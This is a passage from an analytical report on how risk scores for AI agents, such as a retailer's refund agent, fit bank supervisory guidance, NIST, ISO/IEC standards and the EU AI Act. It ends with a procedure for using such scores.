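| Scope of permissions | 1 | 1 |
| Links to other systems | 1 | 2 |
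| Average | 1.67 | 1.78 |

The drafting model gets the higher score, although only the payment agent can lose customers' money. With equal weights, opacity and an unclear origin can outweigh severe consequences. A bank that agrees with the OCC's example could first set a minimum tier based on consequences and autonomy, then use the other factors to decide which controls to add.

The refund agent's score of 12 reflects consequences through its impact rating, but it reflects agency and oversight only if the reviewer considers them when rating likelihood. Adding separate ratings for agency and oversight could count the same safeguard more than once, as AIVSS can with staff approval of refunds. A bank could instead use likelihood and impact to estimate the risk, and agency and oversight to choose the controls.

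The type of oversight also matters, and Morrison Foerster describes two types in the framework. With a human in the loop, someone reviews and approves an action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, someone monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. An alarm that alerts staff after the refund agent has paid out £200,000 would not give them the practical ability to prevent that loss.

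The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A single score usually combines the two. An agent that makes many £20 errors and one that makes a single £500,000 error every few years could have the same average loss, but the first needs better routine checks and the second needs a limit on large payments.

### When a score counts as a model

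Bank supervisors also have guidance on checking models, which comes closer than the OCC's SI framework to describing how to validate a score. On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced guidance from 2011. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation as covering a model's conceptual soundness and an analysis of its outcomes. For a risk score, checking conceptual soundness would include examining the scales and the aggregation rule, and outcomes analysis would include comparing scores with later incidents.

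The supervisors' April guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as calculations in a spreadsheet. It therefore doesn't cover the score a bank gets by multiplying 3 by 4 to rate its fee-refund agent, which a manager uses to decide how closely to watch the agent. The guidance doesn't cover the agent itself either, because it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing.

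If the bank replaced the score of 12 with a simulation of yearly losses, the simulation would probably count as a model because it relies on probability distributions. The bank would then have more reason to validate the better-defined estimate than the bare score. This incentive is poor but probably weak. The supervisors expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank can also apply the same two checks to its simple scores, especially when it uses a score to decide which agents may act without approval.

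### Is the guidance too vague to use?

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, particularly agentic AI, for themselves. *CORTEX* proposes its score in response to a similar gap in NIST's framework.

The complaint that NIST's framework sets no required values is justified where people need to compare results. Two retailers could follow the framework and both report a "high" refund risk, one meaning a 5% chance of losing £10,000 and the other a 50% chance of losing £1 million. An insurer or investor couldn't compare the two ratings. The framework is also hard to fail, because a company chooses its own metrics and tolerance, and often its own assessors.

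The usual defence is that no single formula could suit every context. NIST writes that the same harm may affect groups differently and that acceptable risk depends on the application. The bank supervisors likewise note that a practice that works at one bank may not work at another with a different risk profile. The sepsis score discussed earlier supports this view, since it needed very different thresholds at different institutions. A mandatory formula would also give companies a fixed target to game.

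This defence justifies leaving weights, thresholds and categories of harm open, but some requirements would make sense in any context. A report of an AI system's risk is hard to interpret without the time period, the formula, and a statement of whether the ratings include safeguards. NIST could ask for those details, along with the results of any tests of rater agreement and any comparison with later incidents, without prescribing a formula. Such a rule would place little burden on small companies if they could write "not tested" where they had no results. The refund agent's report would then show a score of 12 with "not tested" beside both rater agreement and comparison with later incidents, and the manager would know how little evidence supported the score.

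## What ISO/IEC standards and the EU AI Act ask of a risk measurement

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover many of the same topics as NIST in a group of voluntary standards. The EU's AI Act will make risk management a legal requirement for companies that supply certain AI systems. The standards and the Act both affect what a company has to do before and after it calculates a risk score, but neither contains a formula for one.

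### How the standards divide the work

Five documents matter most to someone checking a score:

- ISO 31000 describes a general process for managing any kind of risk. An organisation sets its criteria, identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria, treats them and monitors the results.
- ISO/IEC 23894 applies this process to AI. It follows the structure of ISO 31000 and adds sources of risk that matter for AI, such as opacity and the degree of automation.
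- ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to handle AI. Auditors can certify a company against it, unlike the other four.
- ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessments, which examine how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society.
- IEC 31010 is a catalogue of about 40 risk assessment techniques, from brainstorming to Monte Carlo simulation, with the strengths and limitations of each.

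Under ISO 31000, a risk analysis should consider time-related factors, how well existing controls work, and how confident the analysts are in the analysis. The refund agent's score of 12 leaves out all three, as the comparison with NIST's framework showed.

### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

Under clause 6.1.1, a company sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The retailer's rule that a score of 10 or more requires human approval meets only part of this, because it doesn't define which scores would be unacceptable even with approval.

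Clause 6.1.2 covers risk assessment. The company analyses how each risk could affect the company, individuals and society, and, where applicable, assesses how likely the risk is. It then determines the level of risk, compares it with the criteria and sets priorities.

The same clause contains the demand for "consistent, valid and comparable results", which a manager can turn into three checks:

- Results are consistent if a second reviewer, or the same reviewer three months later, would give the refund agent about the same score. An agreement study tests this.
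- Results are comparable if a 12 means the same for the refund agent as for the product-search tool. Both scores need the same scales and time period, and must treat safeguards in the same way.
- Results are valid if systems with higher scores really do carry more risk. Testing this takes evidence from outside the score, such as later failures.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the risk assessment process to be designed so that repeated assessments *can* produce consistent, valid and comparable results. It sets no minimum for agreement between raters and no test of validity. An auditor could therefore accept written scales and trained reviewers as evidence, without seeing any case that two people had rated independently.

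Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment. The company chooses its controls, compares them with a reference list in the standard's Annex A to check that it hasn't overlooked any, and explains in writing why it included or excluded each one. Management then approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risks. A coarse scale gives managers little help with that decision. In an earlier example, the cap cut the refund agent's worst plausible loss by more than two thirds but didn't change its score.

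Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess separately how the system could affect individuals, groups and society, and to take the results into account in its risk assessment. Suppose the separate assessment shows that the refund agent wrongly refuses customers who write in a second language twice as often as other customers. The retailer's impact rating of 4 reflects its own financial loss, so this finding wouldn't change the score. The standard doesn't specify how to combine the two assessments. The retailer could enter wrongful refusals as a separate risk with its own limit, so that it doesn't have to express them in pounds.

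Clauses 8.2 to 8.4 require the company to carry out the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and to check whether its risk treatments work. For the refund agent, a new language model or a higher refund limit would count as a significant change.

### What IEC 31010 says about matrices and indices

IEC 31010 lists risk matrices among techniques for recording and reporting risks, and fault trees, Bayesian networks and simulations among techniques for understanding likelihood and consequences. A company that follows this division would first estimate the probability and loss by another method and then display the result in a matrix, whereas the refund agent's reviewer assigned ratings without making those estimates first.

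It lists several limitations of matrices that earlier sections also found in AI scores. Scales are hard to define without ambiguity, different people often rate the same risk very differently, and nobody can say how many low risks equal one medium risk. A single rating also has to represent a range of possible consequences.

IEC 31010 also warns that a rating depends on how much detail the risk is described in. Suppose the chance of at least one episode of improper refunds is 33% a year, which is a 3 on the UK government's scale and gives the refund agent its score of 3 × 4 = 12. A reviewer then splits the event into four equally likely and independent causes. Each has a chance of about 9.5%, because 1 − 0.905⁴ is 33%. A likelihood of 3 starts at 20%, so each cause gets at most a 2 and scores no more than 2 × 4 = 8. All four entries are now below the retailer's threshold of 10, so the agent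 can pay refunds without approval even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

Composite scores such as *CORTEX* and AIVSS are close to what IEC 31010 calls risk indices. The standard describes indices as a simple way to rank risks, but warns that there is often no underlying model to show whether each scale is linear or logarithmic, or how the factors should combine. Without such a model, the ratings are inherently unreliable, and checking them against real data is especially important. People can also read too much into the result because it is a number.

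This advice is the clearest support in these standards for the checks described in earlier sections. But a company can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without following it, because IEC 31010 is guidance and ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies choose their technique.

### Article 9 and the legal meaning of "high-risk"

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies or uses it under its own name. The provider must:

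1. identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
2. estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise in intended use and in foreseeable misuse
3. evaluate further risks that come to light once the system is in use
4. adopt suitable measures, starting with changes to the design and using warnings and training for what remains.

The provider repeats these steps throughout the system's life. It must judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. Before release, it must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. For example, the provider of a recruitment tool might decide that shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women may differ by no more than 3 percentage points. A prospective study of a risk score involves similar advance commitments, but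 the Act requires them for tests of the AI system, so a tool could pass its fairness test even if the provider's risk score for it were worthless.

The EU AI Act's high-risk category depends on a system's use or its role in a regulated product, not on a risk score. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as marking exams, sorting CVs and scoring people's credit. Safety components of regulated products can also be high-risk, as in robot-assisted surgery. If the retailer built its own CV-sorting tool and rated it 2 for likelihood and 3 for impact, the tool would score 6, half the refund agent's score. It would still be high-risk under the Act, while the refund agent would not.

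Adding human approval can lower the CV-sorting tool's residual score, but the tool is still used for recruitment, which the Act lists. The Act exempts some systems with a listed use, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task and don't profile people. The exemption depends on the system's role in a decision, so no score can establish it. A provider that relies on the exemption must still register the system in an EU database, but now has to submit less information, according to law firm Steptoe's summary of the 2026 changes, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

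### The draft European standard on risk management

Article 9 doesn't define acceptable risk or specify how to estimate risk. A European standard, prEN 18228, is meant to add detail, and iTeh's *AI Risk Management* page presents its May 2026 draft. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. It defines risk as the Act does and notes that severity need not be numerical. A provider could therefore use a composite score, a simulation or a reasoned description.

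The draft's definitions would still rule out the refund agent's score as a measure of risk under Article 9. The draft defines harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. It counts damage to property only when the damage can lead to one of these, and it is not intended for risks to organisations themselves. The retailer's impact rating of 4 means the retailer would lose £200,000 to £1 million, which the draft does not count as harm.

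Interference with a right counts even if the person loses nothing and never finds out, as with covert surveillance. Some rights are absolute, meaning nothing can justify infringing them. A weighted average would be a poor way to score risks to these rights, because good ratings for other harms could offset an infringement. A provider could instead set a minimum tier or a prohibition for these rights and use the score only for other harms.

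The draft's definition of probability already includes how much people are exposed to a hazard and whether they can avoid or limit the harm. A developer who uses this definition and then multiplies by separate ratings for exposure and avoidability would count both twice.

Under the draft, acceptable risk depends on "the current values of society", whereas NIST's framework mostly lets an organisation set its own tolerance and ISO/IEC 42001 lets it set its own criteria. A provider that accepts a 5% chance of unlawful discrimination because its board is comfortable with it would have difficulty showing that the risk is acceptable under society's values. The draft describes consultation as a useful way to include different views when a provider sets its criteria, and it devotes an annex to the objective evidence behind them.

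Like Article 9, the draft treats the overall residual risk separately from individual risks. A provider can calculate the overall risk from probabilities but not from ordinal scores. If a system has ten independent hazards, each with a 5% yearly chance of harming someone, the chance of at least one harm in a given year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A provider might reasonably accept each hazard alone but not all ten together.

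### Deadlines in late 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation of July 8, 2026 that postponed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on July 27, less than a week before many of those rules would have started to apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing gives the new dates:

| Date | High-risk rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
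| August 2, 2028 | AI in regulated products |

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. Once a reference to the standard is published in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption.

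The first such reference, for the quality management standard EN 18286, appeared in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The risk management standard is further behind. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that the committee finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. The formal enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote, began in May 2026. In Germany, the public could comment until November 11, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a listing by the national standards body, DIN.

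The planned publication date is March 30, 2027, about eight months before the rules for listed uses apply. To save time, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows an AI standard to skip its final vote if the enquiry result is positive. The committee would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version, so the first edition could still contain an error that a commenter had pointed out, such as a definition that lets providers count a safeguard twice.

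The process has also drawn criticism for its lack of openness. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman announced a request for the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because the committee's choices, such as whose losses count as harm, are partly political.

A provider that has to comply by December 2027 can't wait for the final text of the standard. It can already write down its criteria for acceptable risk, its test thresholds and its reasons for both, because Article 9 requires these regardless of what the standard contains. It will also need a plan for monitoring the system after release. Steptoe notes that the Commission must issue guidance on these plans, with a template, by September 2, 2027.

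### Scores and standards compared

| | CORTEX | AIVSS | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit assessed | A group of vulnerabilities in a kind of deployment | One vulnerability in one agent | AI systems and how an organisation manages them | An organisation's management system | An AI system and its intended use |
| Output | Score from 0 to 1, and a tier | Score from 0 to 10, and a severity band | Documented outcomes | Risk levels, treatment plan and possibly a certificate | Legal category; for high-risk systems, a judgement that residual risk is acceptable |
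| Method prescribed | Formula with adjustable weights | Formula with set values | None | Process without a formula | Process without a formula |
| Evidence required | Incident counts and expert ratings | CVSS score, ten factor ratings, threat and safeguard levels | Tests and metrics that the organisation chooses | Records of assessments, decisions and approvals | For high-risk systems, technical documents, tests against preset thresholds, and monitoring data |
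| Who checks | No required outside check | No required outside check | The organisation, preferably with independent assessors | Internal auditors, plus a certification body if the company wants a certificate | The provider or an outside body, depending on the system; public authorities |
| Legal force | None | None | Voluntary | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Binding |

None of the five requires anyone to compare the risk score itself with later incidents. The Act comes closest, because a provider must use monitoring data to update its assessment of a high-risk system. But a provider could revise a rating after every incident without checking whether its earlier ratings had predicted incidents.

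### What a crosswalk proves

Companies must often follow several of these documents at once, and a crosswalk shows where they cover the same topic. NIST publishes one that matches items in its framework to clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it matches MAP 5.1, on the likelihood and magnitude of impacts, to clause 6.1.2, on risk assessment. A company that already has records for one can reuse them for the other.

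The matches are much looser for MEASURE 2.13, the item that matters most for a risk score. Under it, an organisation evaluates how effective its metrics and testing processes are. The crosswalk matches this item to guidance on verifying and validating an AI system and on monitoring it in operation. The retailer could follow that guidance and test the refund agent thoroughly without checking whether its risk score works.

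Matches can't be chained either. The guidance on verification and validation also corresponds to MEASURE 2.2, which is about protecting people who take part in evaluations. If matches were equivalences, protecting these participants would be the same as checking a metric. Clause 6.1.2 matches at least eight NIST items, so a company can't show that it has achieved all eight just by meeting that clause.

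The crosswalk contains clerical errors too. It labels B.2.2 "AI policy" in some places and "Customers" in another. These errors are easy to correct, but matching clauses also takes judgement, so two people could match a sample independently and measure their agreement, as two reviewers would for risk ratings.

*The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) connects about 50 risk scenarios and various legal requirements to a single set of 42 controls. Its authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Matching a law to a general control can miss a specific requirement. In one of the paper's examples, a New York City law on automated hiring tools corresponds to the control on fairness testing, but the law requires a specific calculation of disparate impact, which compares selection rates between groups. A company could test fairness in some other way and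 still break the law, so the framework adds the required calculation to the control's list of tasks.

Eisenberg and colleagues explicitly assume that each control they match to a risk reduces that risk by a non-negligible amount, and say that the actual reduction depends on the system and on how the company implements the control. They leave outside bodies to judge whether a company has complied with a law. They describe mapping the framework to Colorado's AI law as validation, but the mapping shows only that the controls cover the law's topics. Showing that the controls reduce harm would require comparing systems with and without them.

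AIVSS also has a crosswalk, which OWASP published with version 0.8. It maps AIVSS to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that companies can get certified against. The mapping could help a security team find the controls relevant to a vulnerability, but it can't justify a particular value in the AIVSS formula.

Suppose the retailer's refund agent has the flaw from the earlier example, with an AIVSS score of 7.35 before mitigation (7.4 when rounded). The retailer gets an AIUC-1 certificate, finds a control that matches the flaw, and claims a strong mitigation. The multiplier for a strong mitigation is 0.67, which lowers the score to 4.9, from High to Medium. If the control is only partly effective, the multiplier should be 0.83 and the score 6.1. The retailer could find out which multiplier is more accurate by attacking a copy of the agent with and without the control.

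OWASP also describes AIVSS as aligned with the four functions of NIST's framework, and calls the score "a data point" for the testing activities under Measure. This is a reasonable description of the score's role, but it doesn't mean that NIST has endorsed the ten factors or the formula.

### What a certificate proves

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is stronger evidence than a crosswalk because auditors have checked the company's management system against the standard's requirements, usually by interviewing staff and looking at a sample of records. If they examine ten of the retailer's risk assessments and find that each has ratings, reasons and an approval, they can conclude that staff follow the process, but the ratings in all ten could still be too low.

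A certificate might be a sign of lower risk if companies with good processes have fewer failures. *CORTEX*'s formula instead gives certified companies higher risk scores. To test whether certified companies have fewer failures, researchers would have to compare incident rates at certified and uncertified companies, allowing for how much each uses AI. A lower rate at certified companies wouldn't prove that certification had caused it, because careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate.

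### A procedure for using a score

A company can still use an imperfect score if the process around it limits the damage that a wrong number can do. The retailer could adopt the following procedure, with limits that suit its own business:

1. List the permitted uses. The score may decide which agents the retailer reviews first and which need human approval. It may not set aside money for losses, determine a system's category under the AI Act, or serve as the only reason to remove a safeguard. The retailer works out the legal category first, because no score can change it.

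2. Write a rationale before using the score. It defines the event, the time period, the scales and the formula, and says whether the ratings include safeguards. It also explains why the retailer chose a score over another technique from IEC 31010, and records the results of any tests of agreement and prediction, or "not tested". To prevent the splitting problem, it fixes how broadly reviewers describe an event. A named manager signs it.

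3. Set minimum tiers. Any system that is high-risk under the AI Act goes in the top tier, whatever its score. So does any agent that can make a payment of more than £10,000 that staff can't reverse. If reviewers lack the information to rate an agent, they mark it "not measured" and a person decides what it may do in the meantime.

4. Control overrides. A manager can move an agent to a higher tier alone, but needs a second person's agreement and a written reason to move it to a lower one. The retailer counts overrides in both directions.

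5. Define review triggers. Reviewers score an agent again after a change to its model, tools, permissions or refund limit, after any single loss above £5,000, and at least every six months. The retailer also audits a random sample of refunds every month.

6. Decide in advance when to drop the score. The retailer stops using it for approval decisions if a second reviewer would change the decision in more than 15% of cases, if the score ranks agents no better than their autonomy level alone, or if managers override more than a third of its tiers.

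The audit in step 5 needs a large enough sample. Suppose the refund agent normally makes 10 improper payments per 10,000 refunds. In a monthly sample of 500, the retailer would expect 0.5 improper payments, and might review the agent whenever it finds three or more. This would cause a false alarm in about 1.4% of months, but if the true rate tripled, the retailer would detect the increase in only 19% of months. If it instead sampled 5,000 refunds and reviewed the agent at 11 or more improper payments, false alarms would be about as rare, and it would detect a tripled rate in 88% of months.

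Checking the limits in step 6 also requires enough data. If a second reviewer changes the decision in 6 of 40 cases, the observed rate is exactly 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 30%. The retailer should say beforehand whether it will act on the observed rate or collect more cases first.

Dropping the score is easier if a replacement is ready. The retailer could require approval for every refund above £100, whichever agent handles it, while it works out how to estimate the risk in pounds. That rule ignores differences between agents, but staff can apply it without rating anything.
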